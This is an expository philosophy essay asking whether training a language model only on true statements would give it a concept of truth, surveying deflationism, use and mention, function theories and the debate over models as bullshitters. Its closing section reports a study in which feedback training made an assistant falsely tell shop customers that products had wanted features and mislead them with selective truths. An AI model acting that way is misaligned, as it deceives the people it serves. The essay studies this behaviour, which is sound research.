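# Can training on only true statements give a language model a concept of truth?

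## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, its corpus, which comes mostly from the internet and mixes sound information with outdated science, myths, lies and jokes. Models also state falsehoods fluently and without warning, which researchers call hallucination. Falsehoods in the corpus may contribute to this, so a model trained only on true statements might make only true statements. It might even come to understand what truth is. Someone could hope that such training would make a model accurate and still think it confused to expect understanding from it.

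One way to make the question precise is to ask how two models of the same design would differ after training on different text. One learns from ordinary text. The other learns from the same amount of text, but with every false assertion replaced by true writing on the same subject (true-only training). The amount has to be equal because models generally improve with more text. Matching the subjects also matters, since myths cluster around topics like diet and vaccines. Otherwise the second model would read less about those topics, which could itself explain a difference between the two.

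### Predicting the next word

The basic training task is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Language Without Propositions* (Jakub Mácha, 2026), a philosophy paper on why models hallucinate, uses the standard example "The capital of France is …". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "Paris", the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1. After each token, training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, without using any label that marks the sentence as true.

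Training treats false sentences exactly the same way. Mácha cites research suggesting that large bodies of text contain the myth that humans use 10% of their brains more often than the correct statement. Suppose that seven passages in ten on the subject repeat the myth and three correct it. A model that gives the myth's wording probability *q* has an average penalty of −(0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. The ideal predictor therefore repeats the myth 70% of the time. Deleting the seven passages lowers the best value of *q* to zero. For a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned only to predict text, training on only true statements directly changes only which words follow which in the training text, and how often, while the task and the penalty rule stay the same.

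Before it produces probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and recomputes that vector at each layer using the surrounding words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, as Mácha explains in *Language Without Propositions*. The word "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". A representation here is a pattern in these numbers that varies with some feature of the text or the world and that the model's later computation uses as a sign of that feature. A pattern that varied with truth but had no effect on what the model did next would not count.

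### Four claims in one

The question "Would the second model have a concept of truth?" tends to combine four claims. The first is that its answers are more often true. The second is that it has a truth representation, an internal state that differs between true and false statements and that the model uses to tell them apart. A stronger claim is that it has beliefs, states that represent the world as being a certain way and count as defective if the world is not that way. The strongest is that it has a concept of truth, so that it can think of a statement as true or false and can consider that its own view might be wrong.

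Something can be accurate without representing truth. A good almanac lists the right capital for every country and has no internal states. A model that had stored the capital of each country could be just as accurate, without anything inside it that registered "Lyon is the capital of France" as false. But Mácha thinks that accuracy on questions whose answers are not in the corpus does require a way of representing truth, so the almanac may show only that accuracy doesn't require one when memory is enough.

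A language model can represent truth without having beliefs. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a tiny model whose internal states came to separate true statements from false ones. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. A state like that can work by tracking what kind of text the model is reading. After one false statement, the model predicts another and produces it. The state fails if it leads to a bad prediction, which is different from being wrong about the world, as a false belief is.

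Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends "modest inflationism", the view that it can be reasonable to ascribe mental states to these systems without crediting them with rich mental lives or human-like workings. Other researchers remain deeply sceptical. The dispute affects the choice of standards for AI. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a system truthful if what it says is true and honest if what it says matches what it believes. They recommend truthfulness as the standard partly because anyone can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something.

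Belief, in turn, does not require a concept of truth. A dog that runs behind the sofa for a ball plausibly believes that the ball is there. If the ball has rolled under the table, that belief is false. The dog can change its mind about where the ball is, but it does not follow that it can think "my belief about the ball was false", which requires thinking about beliefs.

This step is hard to test with a language model because the corpus is full of people talking about truth and belief. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *Assertion and Belief*, using Moore's paradox: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means presenting yourself as believing it. They asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense coming from a speaker named Robin. Overall, the models, like people, ranked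 them below ordinary sentences and above flat contradictions. The models also distinguished asserting from reading aloud. When Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance of the paradoxical sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning switched on and 40 with it off, while acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by 6 and 15 points.

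Then the researchers separately asked each model what Robin could say, given her evidence and beliefs, and what her evidence and beliefs could be, given what she said. The answers were inconsistent. For example, suppose Robin's evidence shows that the gate is closed, but she believes that it is open. When asked what she could say, the models answered that she could assert only that it is open. When asked to interpret her, the same models took "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that" as something she might say. Their written reasoning mostly recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Because the test concerns Robin's beliefs and not the models' own, it cannot show that the models lack a concept of truth, but it does show that correct verdicts on sentences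 about belief are weak evidence that they have one.

A person can also have a concept of truth while holding many false beliefs. An astronomer in 1300 who believed that the sun circles the earth had one, and did not acquire it by learning only true statements.

### What a concept of truth might be

What the strongest claim requires depends on what truth is. The older answer is that truth is correspondence to fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces this view to Aristotle, who said that speaking truly means saying of what is that it is. It also gives Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, in which a belief is true "when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none. On this account, having the concept of truth requires some understanding of statements, the world, and a relation between them. A model trained only on text would have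 obvious difficulty understanding the world.

Deflationists think that this makes truth grander than it is. Their starting point, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), is the equivalence schema:

⟨*p*⟩ is true if, and only if, *p*.

Any statement can take the place of *p* in the schema. For example, "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. Frank Ramsey held in 1927 that putting "it is true that" in front of a sentence adds nothing to its meaning. Paul Horwich's minimalism, the version most often discussed today, holds that truth is a property but has no hidden nature to discover. On this view, the instances of the schema are the basic facts about truth, and everything else about truth follows from them. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich’s Minimalism about Truth* (2023) defines minimalism as the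 view that having the concept of truth means being disposed to accept those instances.

Deflationists say that we have the word "true", even though it adds nothing to a statement, because it lets us generalise. Someone who trusts Smith completely cannot list everything Smith might say. "If Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs" covers only one case, and English has no ordinary way to say "for all *p*, if Smith says that *p*, then *p*". "Everything Smith says is true" covers every case.

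On this account, the concept is much easier to acquire. A learner only has to master the rule that "*p* is true" may be said exactly when *p* may be said, and doesn't have to check sentences against the world. Both *p* and "*p* is true" appear in writing, and language models are very good at learning patterns of usage from writing.

Even following this rule is not automatic for a language model. The rule is about *accepting* a statement, and it is far from obvious that giving a sentence a high probability amounts to accepting it. A thinker can also consider that its own beliefs might be wrong. It is absurd, as in Moore's paradox, to say "I believe that the gate is closed, and it isn't," but it is sensible to say "Some of what I believe is not true." The word "true" is useful for expressing this general thought about one's own fallibility. A model that could only move between "snow is white"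 and "it is true that snow is white" would have only the trivial part of the concept.

### Asserted and reported falsehood

The thought experiment removes false assertions from the training data, but false sentences can still appear inside true ones. For example, it removes the assertion "The earth is flat" but keeps "Some people say the earth is flat," which is true. The distinction goes back to Gottlob Frege, and its best-known statement is in Geach's *Assertion* (1965): the same proposition can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another without any change in its content. A writer who puts "if" in front of a sentence, for instance, no longer asserts it. Geach observes that in print, the only clue that a sentence is asserted is that it isn't part of a longer one. Readers of nonfiction presume that a sentence standing by itself is an assertion, and that a clause inside a longer sentence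 may not be.

Anyone building a true-only corpus would therefore have to judge each sentence by what it asserts. "Jim is convinced that Rome is the capital of France" can stay if Jim is convinced of it. "Jim is aware of the fact that Rome is the capital of France" has to go because it also asserts that Rome is the capital of France, as Geach points out about phrases of this kind. "It is false that Rome is the capital of France" can stay because it is true, but a model trained on that sentence still has to predict "France" after "Rome is the capital of".

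So a true-only corpus can still expose the model to false claims. It can contain histories of discarded theories, trial reports that quote perjured testimony, and books on why people believe that the earth is flat. It leaves out text in which people get things wrong in their own voice. One of the main disputes is how much this omission matters.

A real filter might remove more text than the thought experiment intends. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tests language systems that flag hateful or misleading text and finds that they also flag people who quote such text to rebut it. A filter with this weakness would remove debunkings along with the myths. Adding a definition of the use-mention distinction and some worked examples to the systems' instructions reduced these false alarms, but the systems then detected slightly less of the text that was actually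 hateful or misleading.

### Who decides what is true

Someone also has to decide which statements are true. Evans and colleagues, who list filtering training text as one way to make AI more truthful, acknowledge that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism for judging it will make errors. They worry that political interests could take control of the mechanism, or that it could entrench current opinion. Even honest experts would make mistakes. A careful medical panel in 1970 would have approved the statement that stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers, and might well have rejected a suggestion that bacteria do.

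Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has seriously proposed something like the thought experiment. In June 2025 he said that he would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" and then retrain on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He asked users of his social network X to send in "divisive facts", meaning statements that were politically incorrect but in his view true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. That October xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its models. The company describes the articles as "Fact-checked by Grok", according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times*, so the certifier is itself a language model. In *Elon Musk's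 Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the journalist Bill Adair criticizes the encyclopedia's accuracy but grants that it is good at digging up obscure details.

In practice, a corpus of "only true statements" contains whatever the people or programs that selected them accepted as true. An ideal corpus, in which every statement really is true, is still useful for argument because it lets us assume the best possible data and consider whether a model trained on it would gain a concept of truth.

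### Missing truths and missing truth

Mácha's paper, first posted in January 2026, distinguishes two problems. The truth source problem is that models have no reliable supply of true statements marked as true. The truth representation problem is that they have no adequate way to represent a statement as true or false. He treats the two as independent. A model given "true and only true propositions" might still fail to represent them properly, and a model able to represent truth would gain little without a supply of truths.

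Assuming that all the training text is true solves the truth source problem but not the truth representation problem. Suppose a corpus contains the true statements that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and one in chemistry in 1911. A model trained on it can blend the two and generate the false claim that she won the physics prize in 1911, which appears nowhere in the corpus. Mácha holds that hallucinations are typically of this sort, though he admits that this is hard to support with data. One can use his distinction between the two problems without accepting his thesis that current models contain nothing that corresponds to a proposition.

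Mácha argues that prediction aims at the probable word and so never at truth. In reply, he quotes David Chalmers, who suggests that predicting as well as possible may require largely true beliefs about the world. Another view is that truth is understood by contrast with error, so a learner that never met error would have nothing to distinguish truth from. The tiny model of Ravfogel and colleagues did learn the difference, from data that contained both. More hopeful writers expect true text to reflect so much of the world's structure that a good predictor has to model the world. On accuracy, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models sometimes guess when uncertain, and a guess can be false even if the corpus contains only true statements. Sceptics about learning from examples add that a true-only corpus fits "say what is true" and "say what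 this source would say" equally well. Researchers who train probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as truth from a model's internal activity, disagree about whether the signals they find concern truth or something that usually accompanies it. Some philosophers would deny that even a perfectly reliable model believes anything, because they think a belief must rest on evidence and be revised when the evidence changes.

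## Whether predicting true text can amount to aiming at truth

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. A state can be true without aiming at truth, like a lucky guess, so a model that always answered correctly might still have no beliefs. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text. If that text contains only true statements, matching it usually means matching the facts too. The dispute is over whether this makes truth the aim of the model's internal states.

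### Nothing to check against

Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that predicting true text does not amount to aiming at truth. He separates the "bare-bones" model, which only predicts the next token, from the chatbots and other systems that people build around it. According to Shanahan, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a bare model is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that. Likewise, "the Shire" is a likely way to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and "little star" is a likely way to continue "Twinkle twinkle". The model performs the same task in all three cases, even though the first answer states a fact about the world, the second states a fact about a novel, and the third only completes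 a line in a rhyme.

Training only on true statements would not change this. A novelist doesn't assert that Frodo returned to the Shire, so a corpus without false assertions could keep the novel. The penalty for failing to predict "Shire" would then work exactly like the penalty for failing to predict "Armstrong". Removing falsehoods also doesn't give the model a new way to find anything out. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can check this against standards outside themselves by looking it up, asking someone who knows, or debating it with friends. Shanahan argues that a bare model has no access to a reality against which to measure its words, and no other outside test, such as agreement with other speakers. He concludes that, properly speaking, it has no notion of truth or falsehood.

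He adds that knowing about words is different from knowing about things. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is. He gives the example of knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle". This can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state anything a person could know.

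The rhyme shows that a predictor can get the next word right without knowing any fact, but not that it always can. "4,817 plus 2,966 equals" may appear nowhere in the corpus, and a model that reliably continues it with "7,783" has to do something very like adding. Shanahan considers the possibility that training finds internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He replies that a bare model does not make judgements, so its mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth". His argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The tiny model that Ravfogel and colleagues built could not check anything against the world either, but its internal states still came to separate true statements from false ones, even though it had no way to discover that it had got one wrong.

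In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he is discussing how to use words, in the spirit of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and makes no claim about what models ultimately are. He rejects the view, which many readers attributed to him, that a language model is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. The word "belief" originally applies to creatures that find something out and then act differently. For example, a person can find out whether a pot is full of water by going to look, which a simple chatbot can't do.

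He therefore ranks systems by how comfortably the word "belief" fits them, with fewer caveats needed at each step up. The bare model ranks lowest because it is entirely passive. A chatbot ranks higher because it at least behaves. Systems that take in images come next, then systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally systems that control a robot or a figure in a simulated world. True-only training doesn't move a model up this ranking, because it changes the training data and not what the model can do.

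### Indifference to truth

Another version of the negative view borrows from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986), which distinguishes the liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. In 2024, three researchers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. According to Fisher (2024), they define "hard" bullshit as involving an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, while "soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth, which they understand as the absence of an attitude towards it. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because a system with no attitudes at all has none towards truth.

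By this definition, a model trained on true text would also be a bullshitter, but the definition makes the charge almost too easy to prove. Fisher points out that indifference may itself be a state of mind, in which case a mindless machine can't be indifferent. Even if it can, bullshitting involves *saying* something, which normally requires intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* makes a similar complaint, comparing the charge to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha accepts that models resemble bullshitters but notes that the human bullshitter, unlike the model, understands the standard he ignores and could meet it if he wished.

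Fisher proposes judging a system by its procedure rather than its attitude. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true or false. Unconstrained next-word prediction always counts. A system avoids mindless bullshitting if it checks its draft against outside sources, or passes a calculation to a program that can do it, even if the sources are bad and the answer turns out false. Similarly, people who sincerely repeat what they read in an unreliable newspaper aren't bullshitting.

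Fisher gives an example from her own use of ChatGPT. In October 2023 she asked it to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one in detail. When she made the same request in November, it replied that there was no record of the incident. Fisher notes that other users were still able to get false accounts, so the change may not have lasted. For her, the example shows only that such checks are possible.

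By her definition, even the correct answers of a model trained only on true statements would be mindless bullshit, because nobody assesses the answers themselves. If the model blends two true sentences about Marie Curie into a false one, only the original two were checked, before training. A search engine that copied sentences word for word from the same corpus would not be producing bullshit, since somebody had assessed those sentences.

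Routledge (2025) argues in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that the charge of bullshitting is mistaken. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive as well as an indifference to truth. Indifference alone is not enough, since an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of his lines but is not bullshitting. Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass needle helps us find geographic north by responding only to the earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and on later adjustments to the model.

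If that is right, true-only training should make the model a better compass. But a compass can be very good without aiming at anything. Its needle points to magnetic north even where that differs noticeably from geographic north, and the needle isn't malfunctioning when it does. The traveller who forgot to correct for the difference made the error. So indirect tracking explains how a model could be accurate, but leaves open whether a false answer would be the model's own mistake.

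### Tokens and propositions

Anything that aims at truth must contain something that could be true, and Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* that current models do not. The word "Paris" is neither true nor false. Only a complete claim, which philosophers call a proposition, can be true or false, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of France. A model first assigns vectors to tokens. Mácha holds that the coherence in its output is therefore among words, which tend to go together, and not among claims, which can imply or contradict one another. On this view, a model trained only on true sentences would learn patterns among their words, but their truth would be lost.

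Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from attempts to correct single facts in a trained model. In one case he cites, researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek", which made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha reasons that the model has no dedicated place to store a fact together with its truth value, so changing one fact reshapes a whole region of its vectors. He proposes a different design, in which the basic vectors stand for simple propositions.

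This argument moves too quickly from a model's input to what the model can represent. Printed English expresses propositions even though it consists of letters, which are neither true nor false. After a few layers, the vector for the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, which is how the states in Ravfogel and colleagues' tiny model could differ depending on whether a complete statement was true. David Chalmers looks for propositions in these middle layers. Pretraining adjusts every layer, so Mácha is wrong to object that the middle layers take shape after pretraining, through fine-tuning and editing.

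The Namibia case shows that a model's facts share storage, so that disturbing one can disturb another, but it doesn't show that the model stores no facts. Mácha's argument still supports the weaker conclusion that training a model only on true sentences does not guarantee that it stores them in a form that keeps each truth intact.

### What a belief is for

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that one can grant that a model represents whole claims accurately and still deny that it believes them. They start from the difference between believing and other ways of representing. They don't argue that models know things and so must believe them, since a dictionary can give us knowledge without knowing anything.

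Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not for imagination. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief gave you useful confidence in the kitchen. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams used this idea to explain why nobody can simply decide to believe something, whatever the reward, because a state adopted regardless of its truth would not be a belief. David Velleman, in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), held that believing, assuming and imagining all involve treating a claim as true, but that only belief does so with the aim of getting the truth right.

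From there the argument runs as follows.

1. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever else it is good for.
2. What counts as a defect in a state depends on what the state is for.
3. The internal states of a pretrained model are for helping it assign the right probabilities to the next token, where the training data settles which probabilities are right.
4. So a state that helps with this is doing its job, even if it represents the world falsely, and a state that hinders it is defective, even if it represents the world truly.
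5. So none of these states has truth as its standard of correctness, and none is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues stress that the conclusion holds even if the model builds an accurate picture of the world to predict text. That picture may be the best tool for prediction, but it is still only a tool. If a simpler, false picture predicted the data more efficiently, it would be the better tool, and nothing would be wrong with it.

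A language model can learn a false theory from text that contains only true statements. Suppose a corpus correctly reports where a thousand thrown balls landed, to the nearest centimetre. Newton's laws are, strictly speaking, false, since Einstein's theory replaced them. But they predict every one of those reports as well as Einstein's theory does, with much less calculation. If a model learned Newton's laws from this corpus, further training on next-token prediction would not correct them.

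The argument depends mostly on its third step, which may prove too much. Natural selection shaped human brains for what they contributed to survival and reproduction, and true beliefs were useful for that. If a state couldn't be a belief because it was a tool for something else, people would have no beliefs either. Anyone who accepts the argument about models therefore needs to explain how truth became the standard for human mental states when selection favored reproduction. The usual explanation relies on a theory of functions.

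### How a state gets a function

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed the best-known theories of this kind in the 1980s. They wanted to explain how a physical state could be about something and could get it wrong. Millikan argues that a thing's function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped, not because they thumped, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function and fails at it. This gives a standard of correctness that nobody had to intend.

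Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state a function within one lifetime, as evolution does over many generations. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever when a tone sounds. Some state in its brain occurs when the tone does, and learning connects that state to pressing *because* it occurs with the tone. The state now has the function of indicating the tone. If a similar noise triggers the state, the rat has misrepresented the noise as the tone. Training a language model looks much like this, since it strengthens internal states according to their effect on the penalty.

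One function can also serve another. The heart helps an animal reproduce by pumping blood, and both are functions of the heart. Similarly, human beliefs could serve reproduction by being true, and a model's states could serve prediction by being true. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest something close to this in a passage that Mácha quotes in *Language Without Propositions*. They say that fine-tuning to satisfy human preferences explicitly selects internal states that help outputs meet standards such as factual accuracy. They also think that pretraining alone can sometimes select for states whose content concerns the world, though less directly.

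On this approach, the content of the corpus matters a great deal. In the earlier corpus, where seven passages in ten repeat the 10% myth about the brain, a model that has the facts right and gives the myth's wording a probability of only 0.1 has an average penalty of −(0.7 ln 0.1 + 0.3 ln 0.9), or about 1.64. A model that copies the corpus and gives the myth 0.7 has a penalty of about 0.61. Training on this subject therefore pushes against representing the facts, unless the model also keeps track of who is likely to repeat the myth. If true passages replace those seven, the first model's penalty falls to about 0.11 and the second's rises to about 1.20. In a true-only corpus, a state that follows the facts is never penalized for doing so.

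This is the best case for thinking that predicting true text could amount to aiming at truth. Its weakness is that training never penalizes a state that follows the *text* either. When two things always occur together, it is hard to say which of them a state has the function of tracking. Dretske discussed the example of marine bacteria containing tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide the bacteria down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The magnets' function could be to indicate magnetic north or to indicate water without oxygen. Millikan decides between these by looking at what uses the signal. The bacterium's swimming keeps it alive only if there is safe water in that direction, so she concludes that the signal is about safe water and that the magnetic field is merely how it works.

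Applied to a language model, her test favours the view that the model's internal signals represent the text rather than the facts. The later layers use signals from earlier ones to lower the penalty, which they do by helping to predict the right next word. If the corpus said something false, the right word would be the false one. The facts explain why a true corpus reads as it does, but success in training depends on the corpus. Someone who thinks models have beliefs could reply that the text in this corpus always matches the facts, so success depends on both. The theory of functions therefore turns a question about truth into a question about which description best explains the model's success, and reasonable people can differ about that.

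### True by design

Hofweber and colleagues reach a positive answer by a different route. Their argument is about models trained only to predict whatever text they get, and they think a model can acquire the aim of truth in other ways: human raters can reward it for truthful answers, a camera can make its states responsive to what is in front of the camera, and its makers can choose its training text for being true.

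Hofweber and colleagues say that if a model's makers selected its training text for its truth, because they wanted a model that had learned from truths, one could argue that the model's states are also meant to be true, and so can be beliefs. Text that was largely true by accident would not be enough, they say, because that would have no effect on what the model's states are for. They put the argument cautiously and say that we still need to work out exactly what it takes for a state to have truth as its standard.

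The two cases can differ only in how the corpus was made. Ada checks statements and builds a corpus in which every assertion is true. Ben collects text at random and, by chance, ends up with an identical corpus. Both train a model with the same design, the same initial weights and the same order of text. Because training is a calculation, the same inputs produce the same weights. The two models therefore give the same answers to every question, and a probe that detects truth in one works equally well on the other. Yet the distinction between design and accident implies that only Ada's model can have beliefs.

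Many people will find that hard to accept. Hofweber and colleagues care about rationality partly because it helps to predict and explain behaviour. Here the two models behave identically, so the supposed difference in belief predicts nothing, and no experiment on them could reveal which was which.

The identical-corpora case won't trouble function theorists, who already believe that two physically identical things can have different functions if their histories differ, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. Donald Davidson imagined a lightning bolt turning a dead tree in a swamp into an exact replica of him. Millikan and Dretske accepted that such a creature would at first have no beliefs, because nothing in it would have a function.

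But Davidson's replica has no history, while Ben's model was trained exactly as Ada's was, with the same adjustments at the same moments in response to the same words. If a model's states get their functions from learning, as Dretske thought, then the two models have the same functions, and either both aim at truth or neither does. They differ only in what happened before training began, in Ada's mind and on her desk.

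So the distinction between design and accident needs another kind of function, one that makers give to what they make. A splinter of magnetic rock that happens to float on a leaf may point north as reliably as a compass does, but only the compass is *for* pointing north and can be faulty. In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain what artefacts are for in terms of how people design and use them. Routledge's *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) draws on their work, and on Larry Wright's account of functions, to distinguish several things that "the function of a language model" might mean.

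Makers' purposes do give things a standard of truth. A nautical chart that puts a reef in the wrong place is defective because it is false. But nobody thinks the chart believes anything about the reef. Hofweber and colleagues introduced truth as a standard of correctness to distinguish belief from imagination, and it does, but it doesn't distinguish beliefs from charts. So even if Ada's purpose carries over to her model's states, something else would have to make them beliefs.

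Velleman allowed that a person can aim at truth without intending to, as long as some part of their mind has the job of regulating their beliefs for truth, by forming, revising and dropping them in response to evidence. His account suggests that Ada's model lacks such a part, because Ada does this job herself. When she learns that a statement is false, she removes it from the corpus, but the model doesn't change until she trains it again.

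Ada's purpose makes a difference when the text contains an error. Suppose that both corpora contain one false statement, that stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers, and that both models learn it and predict their text perfectly. Ben's model has done everything he wanted, but Ada's has failed at something, because she wanted a model that was right about ulcers. When they learn that bacteria cause most ulcers, Ada has a reason to correct the corpus and retrain, and Ben doesn't. Her purpose thus affects what people will count as a failure and what they will do about it. "Aims at truth" seems a fair description of Ada and her model taken together, but it is much less clear that it describes the model alone.

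Real cases are also less accidental than Ben's. Most textbooks are true because their authors and editors took care, and anyone who scrapes textbooks from the internet benefits from that care without having planned to. Hofweber and colleagues would still ask whether truth was part of the purpose of the *model*. The makers of an ordinary pretrained model usually wanted a great deal of text, and preferred good text to bad.

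Hofweber and colleagues argue that we can't require a pretrained model to be consistent, because its training text is full of contradictions and its task is to learn that text. People are different because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Truths can't contradict one another, so the assertions in a true-only corpus are consistent even if they got there by accident, as in Ben's case. That removes the objection for both models, though it doesn't make truth the standard for either.

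### Truth or the selector's opinion

Ada makes mistakes, as the ulcer statement shows, and she can approve only what she believes. Hofweber and colleagues raise this problem for human feedback, which one could argue connects a model to what the rater believes rather than to the truth. They point out that a camera has a similar problem, because it connects a model to how things look. Human eyes have this problem too, yet people can still aim at the truth, so a fallible link to the truth doesn't rule out aiming at it.

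Ada can therefore make mistakes and still be aiming at truth rather than at her own opinion. The test is how she would respond to learning that she was wrong. If she learns that bacteria cause most ulcers and says that the old statement should never have been in the corpus, then her standard was truth. A censor who selects whatever agrees with the party line has a different standard, and would keep an approved statement even after learning that it was false.

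Training, however, responds to the text she approved and not to her intention, so it rewards the ulcer statement as much as any true one. Feedback works the same way. Suppose that raters judge a hundred answers and are wrong about ten of the questions. A model that always tells the truth gets their approval 90 times, and a model that always says what they believe gets it 100 times. Training therefore favours the raters' opinion wherever it differs from the truth. If functions come from the makers' purposes, the model's states may have the function of being true. If functions come from what training selected, the states' function is better described as matching what the selectors accepted.

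### What human feedback rewards

The usual method of feedback training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Hofweber and colleagues hope this can make a model's states aim at truth, since raters can reward truthful answers. Shanahan expects less, and describes the result as a slightly perturbed model of the same human text. Mácha doubts that the method is even reliable, because correcting one answer can make others worse.

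Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what such training did to two fairly small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe. To estimate belief, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it gives to the statement being true. They then record whether it actually claims that the statement is true when talking to a user (*y* = 1) or claims that it is false (*y* = 0). The index is

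BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *μ*₁ is the average *p* for statements the model claimed were true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it claimed were false, *σ* is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it claimed were true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose that a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it also claims that the third is true, the index rises to about 0.34. If it claims that only the first and last are true, its claims have no correlation with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score about 0.01, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth.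 A model that faithfully reported false beliefs would score the same, because the index measures whether claims depend on beliefs, not whether the beliefs are correct.

In the experiment, a customer of an imaginary online shop wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant has private information about the cheapest option, which may show that the product has the feature, show that it lacks it, or leave this unknown. Each of these three conditions had 1,200 scenarios. Before feedback training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the scenarios where the information showed it didn't, and in 20.9% of those where this was unknown. After training, these figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

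Liang and colleagues interpret this mainly as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, rather than confusion about what is true. The model's answers to the multiple-choice question had changed much less than its sales talk. They also report very high scores for two larger models on another test, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores deserve less weight because the test included only scenarios with unfavourable information, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure, and because the correlations printed next to the scores are ten times too large to produce them.

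A model can also mislead people with true statements, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. An assistant selling a risky investment fund might say that the fund has historically had strong returns and leave out the risk. In the shop, paltering became more common after feedback training, and its harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. Training only on true statements would not protect against this, since every sentence in a paltering answer could come from a true corpus.

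The results are compatible with the claim that feedback can give a model the aim of truth. The training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction, and customers like to hear that the cheapest product has what they want. If anything, this supports the idea that a model's states come to serve whatever training rewards. Raters who could see the product information and scored answers for accuracy would have rewarded different answers. But the results do show that human feedback doesn't necessarily reward truth. A model's makers would have to reward truth specifically, using raters who can recognise it.

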